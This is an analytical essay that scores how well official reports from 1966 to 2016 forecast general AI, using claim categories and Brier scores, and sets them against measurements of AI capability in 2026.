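# How earlier government reports judged general AI, and how those judgments have aged

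## What the reports claimed and how such claims can be scored

In October 2016 the White House published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, in which a committee of officials judged that general artificial intelligence (AI) "will not be achieved for at least decades". General AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), means a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks. Since the 1960s governments have asked officials, scientists and business people for many such reports on what AI can do and what the state should fund or regulate. These reports often state or imply a view of how near machines are to general human abilities.

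No one can know yet whether the 2016 committee was wrong. "Decades" means at least two, and the cover letter, signed by the president's science adviser and the US chief technology officer, described machines with broad intelligence comparable to that of humans as "very unlikely" in "the next 20 years". That period ends in October 2036, and no one can call the forecast correct until then. General AI in 2029 would be strong evidence against the forecast but would not strictly refute it, because very unlikely things sometimes happen.

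The officials contrasted general AI with narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task, such as translation or a board game. The systems that matter most in 2026, general-purpose AI models, fit neither category. Each is a single model, usually trained on very large amounts of text and other data, that people can use for many different tasks. Such a model is far broader than anything the officials meant by narrow in 2016, but it may still fall well short of a person across the full range of tasks. Definitions of AGI also vary in how strict they are. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* defines AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on "most tasks". A system could meet that definition and still do very badly at a fifth of what people do, so each judgment must be scored against the definition its author used.

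### Four kinds of claim, four verdicts

The 2016 document has examples of all four kinds of claim that matter for judging such reports.

| Kind of claim | What it asserts | Example from 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecast | Something will or will not happen by a stated year | Human-level general intelligence is "very unlikely" within 20 years |
| Status judgment | Where the technology stands at the time of writing | A "broad chasm" seems to separate narrow from general AI |
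| Route judgment | Which line of research will or will not lead to general AI | Researchers cannot feasibly generalise one narrow solution into broad intelligence |
| Policy judgment | How much general AI should weigh in present policy | Long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy" |

Each claim gets one of four verdicts: borne out, contradicted, still open, or too vague to score. Scoring a forecast with a date is mostly a matter of waiting for that date, but a judgment about the state of AI has to be checked against evidence from the time it was made. For example, a machine writing good software in 2026 would not prove that the chasm between narrow and general AI described in 2016 was imaginary.

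A judgment about whether a method can lead to general AI can be proved wrong long before general AI arrives. Suppose an expert panel says that a certain method will never produce a single system that can both translate languages and write programs. One such system built with that method would prove the panel wrong, whether or not general AI ever follows. Proving the panel right is much harder, because a method that has failed so far may still succeed later.

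Policy judgments are hard to score because they rest partly on values, and events can test only their factual premises. For instance, the 2016 committee argued that a government should adopt almost exactly the same near-term policies whether or not fears of superintelligent machines were justified. One can check that against later events, but no later event can settle how much a government ought to have worried about a small chance of something very bad.

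The label "too vague to score" applies to claims like "general AI remains a distant prospect", which no event could contradict because it gives no date and no threshold.

### Scoring a probability

When a forecaster gives a number, a finer measure is available. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

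Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

The Brier score of a probability forecast is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one committee gives general AI a 10% chance of arriving by some year, and another gives it 40%. If general AI arrives by then, the first committee scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and the second scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36. If it doesn't, they score 0.01 and 0.16. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of the individual scores. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, which is a useful minimum standard for competence.

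Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *q* but announces *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), where lower is better. The forecaster controls only the first term, which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so expressing either more or less confidence than they have worsens their expected score.

Government reports tend to express likelihood in words rather than numbers. If "very unlikely" means 10%, the 2016 letter's Brier score in 2036 will be 0.01 if the event has not happened and 0.81 if it has. If it means 2%, the possible scores are 0.0004 and 0.96. The score therefore depends on a number the reader chose. A single forecast also proves little, because the committee with better judgment can easily get the worse score once. The wording of most government claims allows no finer measure than the four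 verdicts. The Brier score is more useful for the forecasters and surveyed experts who gave probabilities.

### Who writes the reports, and what their silence is worth

White House staff and other officials drafted the 2016 report under a government subcommittee with members from twenty departments and agencies, from the CIA to the Social Security Administration, and a senior committee then concurred. JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the US government, wrote on AI for the Pentagon in 2017. In the same year, Britain commissioned a review from the computer scientist Wendy Hall and the technology executive Jérôme Pesenti. Congress created the US National Security Commission on AI by law, and the commission delivered its final report in 2021.

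Who wrote a report affects how much its judgments are worth as evidence. A sentence that twenty agencies can all accept will probably be moderate. Outside scientists can be blunter, but they bring loyalties to their own schools of research. A commissioned review answers the question set by its commission, which may have nothing to do with general AI.

A report's silence on AGI is hard to interpret. If ministers ask how to grow an AI industry and the reviewers never mention AGI, they may have thought it too remote to discuss or outside their remit. Silence can be treated as a policy judgment only if the terms of reference covered long-run capabilities or risks and there is evidence that the reviewers knew AGI was under discussion, such as a witness who raised it. Even then, we can infer only how much weight they gave the subject, not when they thought AGI might arrive.

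### What AI systems could do by late 2026

Scoring any of these claims requires knowing how AI developed afterward. The most quoted measure of that progress is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, has people and models attempt the same tasks, fits a curve to each model's success rate against the human time, and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT; 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023; 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025; and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

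METR then ran short of hard tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented an updated measurement on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing a report in The Information, says that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

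The trend in these figures is solid, but the individual values are imprecise. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) changed its task suite in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, and the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131.

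A deeper complaint is that the tasks differ from real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR itself concedes: a machine scores every task, no other agents interfere, resources are rarely scarce and few mistakes have serious consequences. He also objects that the human times come from a very small and biased sample of METR's peers. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written in May 2026 before GPT-6 Astra, adds that a 50% success rate is a low threshold when reliability is the main weakness of these systems, and that the chart covers only software work.

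Scores on benchmarks outside software rose just as fast. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and humans can solve all of them. At its release in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. In September, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness (a harness is the software that feeds a model its task and manages its notes). Astra also scored 99.9% on a harness with context-management features that OpenAI designed. The foundation treats the Standard score as the like-for-like figure, and it is the right one for comparing models. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score at the July 2025 launch was about 5%. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) that Astra scored 97.6%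 on a corrected version, after which the benchmark's maintainer, Epoch AI, declared the tier saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish between strong models.

Figures on how much AI contributes to building AI come mainly from the companies themselves. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its Claude models "lead" 26% of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, which is a reason for caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents finished on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the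 systems that serve models to users.

METR has seen more than most outsiders, because four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. It published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's internal index of benchmark scores since October 2025 had run at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Its best guess was that AI assistance caused about 80% of the speed-up. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set itself a threshold of two years of progress in one (RSI is recursive self-improvement, AI speeding up the making of better AI). Anthropic said in August that it had not reached that threshold. METR's central estimate is about at that threshold.

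Relying heavily on this assessment would be a mistake. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) carries a post in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes would give others a roadmap. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that a sceptic of runaway self-improvement found the assessment "missing too much", and that METR's own Ajeya Cotra wanted far more concrete evidence in public.

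The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found that rising spending and other inputs appear to account for much of it. METR also warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real gain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic staff guessed in Slack polls that the newest internal model made them around 12 times as productive, which METR called very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) had similarly found that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff showed little because of its small sample and framing.

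### What they still do badly

The models mostly lacked judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The likely reason is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as it can in code and mathematics but not in choosing a research direction.

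AI agents are also weak at open-ended improvement. METR gave six models up to $10,000 per run to shorten the training of a small language model. This task is a public contest in which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 for each one-percent gain. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the agents were better value than people only up to a budget of $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of about 1 and 1.5 percent. Newer models may do better.

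Real workplace tasks are also harder for agents than benchmark tasks. From figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons inferred from benchmark scores are 33 times the OpenAI figure. Some of that gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may need as little as a tenth of that time. Correcting for the full tenfold difference still leaves a gap of about a factor of three.

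### Whether any of this is general AI

Someone who thinks AGI has arrived can point to Astra's breadth. The model scores near the maximum in advanced mathematics and well above 50% on puzzles that every model failed in March, and it can do days of software work. The ARC Prize Foundation, which published the puzzle scores, said it was not claiming Astra is AGI. Marcus rejected the label, as the newspaper Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026). In May he had argued that success on software tasks is "Not general intelligence". The newer mathematics and puzzle results weaken the part of his argument that rested on software alone, but not his point about reliability.

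The sceptics have the better case on the 2016 definition, "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks", because one clear gap is enough to fail it. But the definition does not specify which person. Most adults could not design an evaluation that METR's staff would find useful, so Astra's failure to do so counts against it only if the comparison is with an expert. No institution has the authority to settle this, and people could still be arguing after October 2036 about whether the outcome the committee thought very unlikely had happened.

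## Official verdicts on AI from 1966 to 1993, whose outcomes are known

Official judgments from the early decades of AI are easier to score than the White House forecast of 2016, because their outcomes are known. Most came during or soon after a period of very high hopes. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traces the best-known early predictions to their sources and puts the peak of the hype between 1956 and 1973. Herbert Simon, one of the field's pioneers, said in 1957 that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines able to design better machines would set off an explosion of scientific progress by 1978. In 1970 he expected a machine far beyond any human intellect in 1994, give or take ten years. None of these predictions came true on time.

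Later accounts exaggerate some of the hype. In 1970 Life magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another pioneer, as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found so many errors in the article that he doubts its quotations.

The psychologist and computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider wrote in 1960 that a study group on Air Force research expected it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking or problem solving of military significance. If the group meant that such machines would arrive around 1980, it was wrong. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Daniel Crevier's view that at the end of the 1970s the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had a decade before. Licklider himself thought people and computers might work in partnership for 15 years before machines could manage alone,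 but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

### ALPAC on machine translation

By the early 1960s the US Defense Department, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had supported research on machine translation for about a decade. They asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice, and in April 1964 the academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee, whose members included linguists, a psychologist and the AI researcher Alan Perlis. Two other members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation but had become disillusioned and given it up, according to *ALPAC*, a reassessment by Hutchins (1996).

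Most of ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) is about human translators, because the committee wanted to know whether machines could do the job better or more cheaply. The Air Force ran the main working system in the US at its Foreign Technology Division in Ohio, where a computer translated about 100,000 Russian words a day and people corrected the output. This cost about $36 per 1,000 Russian words, compared with $40 for the division's own translators and $33 for outside contractors. Another government office, the Joint Publications Research Service, charged $16 per 1,000 English words and produced better translations. The $36 left out overheads and equipment costs, so the true gap was wider. The Air Force system took 109 days on average to deliver a document, while the Joint Publications Research Service promised 50 pages in 15 days.

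Readers of machine translations also understood less. In a test by the American Institutes for Research, people reading unedited machine translations of physics texts were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. Human editing cut those gaps to 11% and 13%. In the earth sciences, editing only narrowed the comprehension gap from 25% to 23%. The committee printed sample translations, including one that rendered "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets", so that readers could judge the quality for themselves.

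The committee defined machine translation as producing useful text without human editing. No one had achieved that for general scientific writing, and the committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect" of it. It thought a sudden breakthrough very unlikely but did not rule one out. It also quoted Victor Yngve, who led the translation project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and was convinced that fully automatic translation would be feasible some day, but said no one knew how soon.

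The committee was right about the state of the technology at the time, and its forecast, which covered only the immediate and predictable future, also proved correct. Hutchins agrees that the committee was right to be sceptical, but he faults its method. It compared the output of four systems, two of them experimental prototypes, with sentences from a 1954 demonstration. The 1954 sentences read better because the demonstration's designers had built it to handle a small set of sentences. Hutchins also objects that the committee considered only what the US government and US scientists needed, which was mostly to read Russian.

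That narrow focus affected the committee's policy judgment. The committee found no shortage of translators: the Joint Publications Research Service had about 4,000 under contract and used some 300 in an average month. It suggested that heavy users of translations might do better to learn Russian, since a scientist could learn enough to read papers in his own field in 200 hours or less. These were good reasons for the sponsoring agencies to stop funding machine translation in the hope of quick practical results, but they had little bearing on what translation might be worth to businesses trading in many languages.

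ALPAC didn't recommend abandoning the whole subject. In a later statement that the committee endorsed, Pierce proposed spending $2.5 to $3 million a year on research on language with computers, at four or five centres. But the public and other scientists concluded from the report that machine translation had failed. Hutchins says the report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for some twenty years, though a project at Wayne State University lasted until 1972 and one at the University of Texas until 1975. Nelson (1967), reporting in Science, named the CIA among the few US institutions that still had projects. The committee estimated past federal spending at about $20 million over ten years. Hutchins thinks $12 to $13 million is more accurate, because much of the military money probably went on computer equipment.

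The date when machine translation became useful depends on how rough a translation readers will accept. The Air Force ran its machine until 1970 and then replaced it with SYSTRAN. Hutchins believes that a precursor of SYSTRAN had produced one of the four poor samples that ALPAC printed. By the committee's stricter standard, useful machine translation came much later. Prószéky writes in *Almost fifty years after the (first?) ALPAC report* that adding knowledge of grammar and meaning had not improved the programs as expected, and that the situation changed significantly in the 1990s, when large collections of text became available. People now routinely read unedited machine translations. Those who treated ALPAC's verdict as permanent turned out to be wrong, but Hutchins found in 1996 that many people still said it was an indisputable fact that machine translation had failed.

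### The Lighthill report

James Lighthill relied on ALPAC's conclusion in 1972 and wrote that nothing since had shaken it. Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician best known for his work on fluids, had no background in AI. Britain's Science Research Council, the main funder of university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI research, and its chairman wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and corresponding with researchers, and he insisted that the result was only a "highly personal view". The council published it as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), with comments from four other scientists.

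Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories:

- **Category A, advanced automation**, aimed to replace people in specific practical tasks, such as reading print, translating or assembling products.
- **Category B, building robots**, was supposed to be a bridge between the other two. By a robot he meant any device or program that mimics human abilities without doing a useful job, so a program that played chess or moved imaginary blocks around a table counted as one.
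- **Category C, computer-based studies of the central nervous system**, built models to test theories in psychology and brain science.

Lighthill thought automation and brain modelling had produced respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. He thought robot building had failed, and without it he saw no reason to treat AI as a single subject.

AI researchers objected first to the categories, then to the verdict. Donald Michie, who worked on machine intelligence at Edinburgh, complained that category B really meant any experimental program with no obvious use in the other two, so computer chess fell into B while parcel packing by robot counted as A. The American AI pioneer McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, argued that the scheme had no place for what he considered the field's main scientific activity, studying how problems can be solved, whether by neurons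 or transistors. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, made the same point and proposed that B stand for basic research.

Lighthill's critics were right that he ruled out the possibility that robot building had worthwhile aims of its own, since he asked only what it contributed to automation and brain science. But another commentator, the Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham, broadly agreed with Lighthill and thought AI had taken credit for programming ideas that came from elsewhere. He called "artificial intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a mixed group of activities, and thought it would be disastrous to fund all of them or none.

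### The combinatorial explosion

Lighthill singled out the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. Suppose a program solves a problem by trying sequences of actions. If there are *n* possible actions at each of *r* steps, there are *n*^*r* sequences to try. With 10 actions per step, a computer that checks a million sequences a second can try all the 10-step sequences in under three hours, but it needs about 32 years for the 15-step ones. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three steps deeper in the same time. Lighthill therefore expected little help from faster machines.

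The usual remedy is a heuristic, a rule of thumb for choosing which options to try. If a heuristic keeps only the two most promising actions at each step, 15 steps produce 32,768 sequences, which the same computer checks in a fraction of a second. However, the program may discard the one sequence that works.

McCarthy replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and had developed heuristics to deal with it. This answers the charge that they had overlooked the problem, but Lighthill had a better argument, which was that the heuristics came from people. A chess program judged positions by a formula its programmers had built from human knowledge of the game, and the computer contributed mainly speed. Such programs worked only where someone had put in detailed knowledge of one subject, so success in chess or chemistry did not lead to a general problem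 solver.

McCarthy corrected Lighthill on one detail, pointing out that experiments had shown a chess program's choice of which moves to examine mattered even more than its formula for judging positions. Sutherland agreed with Lighthill on the larger point, that no solution was in sight to the problem of getting a program to create its own heuristics. But he disagreed about what followed from this, because he thought no one could yet know how far, or how soon, research would overcome the difficulty.

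### How Lighthill's statements fared

Several of Lighthill's correspondents still made bold predictions. One thought an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge was possible in the 1980s, and another wrote of machine intelligence exceeding human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill reported, however, that those who had studied the work generally concluded it was unrealistic to expect highly general learning systems with large stores of knowledge in the twentieth century. He agreed, writing that a general-purpose program "seems as remote as ever".

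Lighthill's timing was close to the majority view among specialists. Muehlhauser reports the results of a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Michie published. Only 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years, and 42% thought they would take longer than 50. The first two groups were wrong, since in 2022, 50 years after the survey, GPT-3.5 had a time horizon of about 30 seconds. Lighthill disagreed with the specialists mainly about whether basic AI research deserved money.

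His individual statements fared very differently:

| Lighthill's statement | Kind of claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Chess programs play like experienced amateurs, and masters beat them easily | Status judgment | Borne out. McCarthy did not dispute it |
| Machine reading of handwriting "appears completely out of reach" | Status judgment | Reasonable in 1973, but contradicted as a lasting limit: machines now read handwriting |
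| Programs succeed only with detailed human knowledge of one subject built in | Route judgment | Fitted the evidence of the 1970s and 1980s; contradicted by general-purpose AI models |
| Highly general learning systems will not arrive in the twentieth century | Dated forecast | Borne out |
| Within 25 years AI will break up into the fields that apply it | Dated forecast | Contradicted. Much work did specialise, but AI survived as a field |
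| Robots have "negligible hope" of approaching human hand-eye coordination | Route judgment | Too vague to score, since it has no date |

Lighthill's statement about chess described only the programs of his day, though it is often remembered as a failed prophecy. McCarthy did bet on the future, and stood to lose £250 if programs did not play better by 1978. He added that he wouldn't be extremely surprised to lose, and that he saw no way to set a date by which programs must reach master level. Computers now beat the best human players, but this doesn't contradict Lighthill, who never claimed that chess was permanently beyond them.

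Lighthill also declined to forecast beyond 2000, because he considered such speculation too uncertain to guide research decisions. It would therefore be unfair to judge his forecasts by the AI systems of 2026, but those systems do refute his account of how programs succeed, which he stated as a general finding. The arithmetic of the combinatorial explosion still holds, yet one system can now handle language on almost any subject. General-purpose AI models acquire their knowledge in training, so no one has to write it down for each subject in advance.

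### What happened to British research

The report had a large effect on AI in Britain. In June 1973 the BBC broadcast a debate from the Royal Institution between Lighthill, Michie, McCarthy and the psychologist Richard Gregory. According to the introduction to the archived report, the academic establishment and the funding council lost confidence in AI for almost a decade. One history that Muehlhauser quotes says the British government ended support for AI research in all but two universities. Lighthill had forecast that robot building would lose prestige and then money. That forecast is weak evidence of foresight, because he was advising the body that funded the research and so helped to make it come true.

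It is harder to decide whether the cuts were a mistake, because no one can know what would have happened without them. Sutherland defended basic research but admitted that Britain had little first-class work of that kind and that much of it was about seven years behind the leading American laboratories. He thought there were too few good researchers to spend £1 million at once, and proposed instead to send students to America and buy computers that could run American software. He also warned that without basic research the applied projects would run short of new ideas and trained people.

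Applied work over the next ten years gives Lighthill some support. He had praised Dendral, an American program that worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements, as an example of what detailed knowledge of one subject could achieve. Expert systems, which capture how human specialists make decisions in a narrow field, showed the value of such knowledge in business. One of these, R1, configured orders for the computer maker DEC and by 1986 was saving it an estimated $40 million a year. But Sutherland credited basic research with the programming languages that all of AI used, and McCarthy named Dendral as one of the few practical successes with a specifically AI character. Even McCarthy, though, described AI's contributions to applications as mostly peripheral to its central ideas.

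### The Fifth Generation and the return of official optimism

By the early 1980s governments had become hopeful again. In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, which ran from 1982 to 1992. The United States responded with a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, meant to keep the country competitive. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing programme in 1983. In Britain, a review meeting in September 1982 led to a large programme of AI research under the government's Alvey plan, which restored the funding lost after Lighthill's report.

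Whether the Japanese forecast came true depends on what "intelligent" meant. If it meant general AI, the forecast was wrong, because no such machine existed in 1992. If it meant computers that could apply expert knowledge in narrow fields, American companies already had those by the mid-1980s. Without a definition, the goal is too vague to score. The American consortium is easier to understand as a reaction to a competitor than as a judgment about AI, because Japan had announced only a plan.

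Muehlhauser thinks the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about expert systems and hardly about general AI. The collection of forecasts he examined contains only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, all based on trends in computing power. Business spending on AI grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, but Drew McDermott opened a 1984 panel discussion by describing "deep unease" among researchers who had been in the field for more than a few years. They feared that excessive expectations would end in disaster, which the panel called an "AI winter". Scientists who remembered the 1960s were warning against overconfidence while their governments were expanding their AI programmes.

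Within twenty years, officials had thus been both too sceptical and too optimistic about AI. The sceptics, ALPAC and Lighthill, looked at the best programs available, found that they depended on rules and knowledge that people had written by hand, and correctly concluded that such programs were far from general ability. Their conclusions held for decades, until researchers found a different method.

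A few people had guessed that a different method might be needed. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested in 1961 that translation and pattern recognition might require a new type of computer in which no single component does an easily described job. Modern AI is much like this, although it runs on conventional digital hardware. It relies on deep learning, which uses large amounts of data to train many-layered networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons.

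Lighthill knew of early research on such networks. He mentioned its potential value for tasks such as classification and thought its more speculative theorists had a real role. But he treated it as brain science, and it did not change his view of what machines would be able to do.

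## The 2016 White House report: general AI not "for at least decades"

By 2016 the neural networks that Lighthill had classed as brain science were the main reason for the new enthusiasm about AI. The National Science and Technology Council noted that the best error rate on a popular image-recognition test had fallen from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. The success of very large networks had surprised some experts. The council knew all this when it judged, in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that general AI was at least decades away.

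The subcommittee on machine learning and AI that wrote the report was formed only in May 2016, and the report came out on 12 October. Ed Felten, a deputy US chief technology officer, and Michael Garris of the National Institute of Standards and Technology co-chaired the subcommittee. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) held five public workshops between 24 May and 7 July, each with a university or professional body, and more than 2,000 people attended. Speakers at the Pittsburgh workshop on safety and control included Dario Amodei, who was first author on a new paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and now runs Anthropic.

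The public could also comment in writing. OSTP (2016) set a deadline of 22 July and would not consider responses over 2,000 words. It received 161 responses, which Felten and Lyons (2016) released in September and described as coming from individuals, academics, non-profit organisations and industry. The responses were not a poll of experts, and the first few pages of OSTP's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) include a truck driver's plea to protect driving jobs, a joke about welcoming our new overlords, and three numbered responses from one person.

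### The evidence for "decades"

The officials were right that a "broad chasm" separated narrow from general AI in 2016. Existing systems could play games, translate or recognise images, but each did one kind of job. Even the best image models made mistakes no person would, and some identified random noise, with high confidence, as a particular object. The officials also quoted the *Concrete Problems* paper, whose running example is a cleaning robot, and remarked that such a robot might be superhuman at spotting dirt and still not know to keep a wet mop away from an electrical outlet.

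The report was also right that attempts to reach general AI by expanding narrow systems had made "little headway" over many decades, as the expert systems of the 1980s had shown.

In a footnote, the officials explained why they thought this approach had failed. They saw narrow AI as a set of separate problems that each seemed to need its own methods, so no one could feasibly turn one narrow solution into generally intelligent behaviour. This view was already a little out of date, because the same report described how deep learning had succeeded at many different tasks. General-purpose AI models have since contradicted it. Developers train these models largely to predict the next word in a text, which looks like a narrow task, but the same model can then translate, write programs and solve mathematics problems. Nobody knows yet whether training models this way will lead to general AI, but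 it has produced much more general behaviour than the officials thought feasible.

The forecast that general AI would not arrive "for at least decades" is still unresolved. The officials presented it as the consensus of "the private-sector expert community", with which their senior committee agreed. They cited no survey showing such a consensus, and in a footnote to the same sentence they reported that expert opinion on the arrival date ranged "from 2030 to centuries from now". Since 2030 was 14 years away, some experts evidently expected general AI in less than two decades. The officials could fairly have called their forecast the majority view, but not a consensus.

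Most of the footnote is about past over-optimism. Herbert Simon's ten-year forecast for computer chess took 40 years to come true, and machine translation had become usable only in the several years before the report. The officials warned readers not to assume that a machine able to do one task would soon have much broader abilities, which was sensible advice about chess programs. But they also recorded that progress since 2010 had been faster than AI experts expected. If experts have erred in both directions, the reasonable response is to widen the range of possible dates, and the officials used the record only to argue for later ones.

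"Private-sector" is an odd description of AI experts, many of whom worked at universities. The officials seem to have used it for anyone outside the federal government, since the workshop hosts they called "private-sector co-hosts" included the University of Washington, a public university.

The written comments give some support to the claim of a consensus. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of highly capable AI, collected extracts from them in *White House submissions and report on AI safety*. Stephen Smith, writing for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said most AI researchers were sceptical about the prospects of superintelligent AI. Sven Koenig, writing for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, reported that most experts thought AI worked well only in specialised domains. He described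 superhuman, broadly intelligent systems as decades away and perhaps impossible. The Niskanen Center (2016), a Washington think tank, called general AI unlikely in the near term.

However, Smith and Koenig were writing about machines that far outdo people, a more demanding standard than general AI. A researcher could consistently expect human-level AI in 2035 and superintelligence in 2060. Among the other respondents, MIRI's Nate Soares wrote of "high levels of uncertainty about the future of AI among experts". The company GoodAI explained how it was trying to train a general system, and an engineer at Boeing thought a laboratory in Iceland had already built a first prototype. The engineer was wrong, at least by the White House definition, but the comments still ranged far more widely than the word "consensus" suggests.

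### A survey that pointed to 2040

Later, the report cites a survey of AI researchers by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, in which half the respondents put the chance of human-level general AI by 2040 at 50% or more. Since 2040 was 24 years away, the survey is compatible with the report's forecast if "at least decades" means just over two decades. But it is very hard to reconcile with the forecast in the cover letter, where the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, called general AI "very unlikely" within 20 years.

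Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance of general AI by 2040, and that the chance of its arriving in any one year, if it has not arrived already, is a constant *h*. The chance of no general AI in the 24 years from 2016 to 2040 is then (1 − *h*)²⁴ = 0.5, so *h* is about 2.8%. The chance that it arrives within the first 20 years is 1 − (1 − *h*)²⁰, or about 44%, which people would not normally call very unlikely.

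Both claims could be true if progress speeds up towards the end. But if the chance of general AI is 12.5% by 2036 and 50% by 2040, it would need a 43% chance of arriving in the four years after 2036, given that it hadn't arrived in the 20 years before. Such a steep acceleration is possible, but nobody in the report argued for it.

The officials fairly described the survey's predictions as "highly uncertain", but the same criticism applied equally to their own forecast. In a footnote to the same passage, they cited a review of 50 years of technology forecasts, which found that forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips, and a study of 95 predictions about AI, most of which had put general AI within the next 20 years. They offered both as reasons why monitoring AI might be difficult, but did not qualify the forecast in the cover letter.

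### "Very unlikely" in October, "unlikely" in December

On 20 December 2016, the White House published a second report, on jobs, titled *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (Executive Office of the President, 2016). Its cover letter repeats the October forecast almost word for word, but the copy sent out under embargo describes general AI within 20 years as only "unlikely". Holdren and Smith signed both reports' cover letters, ten weeks apart, and the second gives no reason for the change.

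The missing "very" makes a large difference under the US intelligence community's analytic standards, Intelligence Community Directive 203, which assign "very unlikely" a probability of 5 to 20% and "unlikely" 20 to 45%. The White House letters were not intelligence assessments, and Holdren and Smith may never have had these ranges in mind. But the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were both on the October subcommittee, and there is no better official scale.

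The ranges make it possible to work out how the forecasts could score. If a forecaster states a probability *p* and the true chance is *q*, the expected Brier score is

*p*² + *q*(1 − 2*p*)

For any *p* below 50%, this is better than a coin flip's 0.25 as long as

*q* < 0.25 + *p*/2

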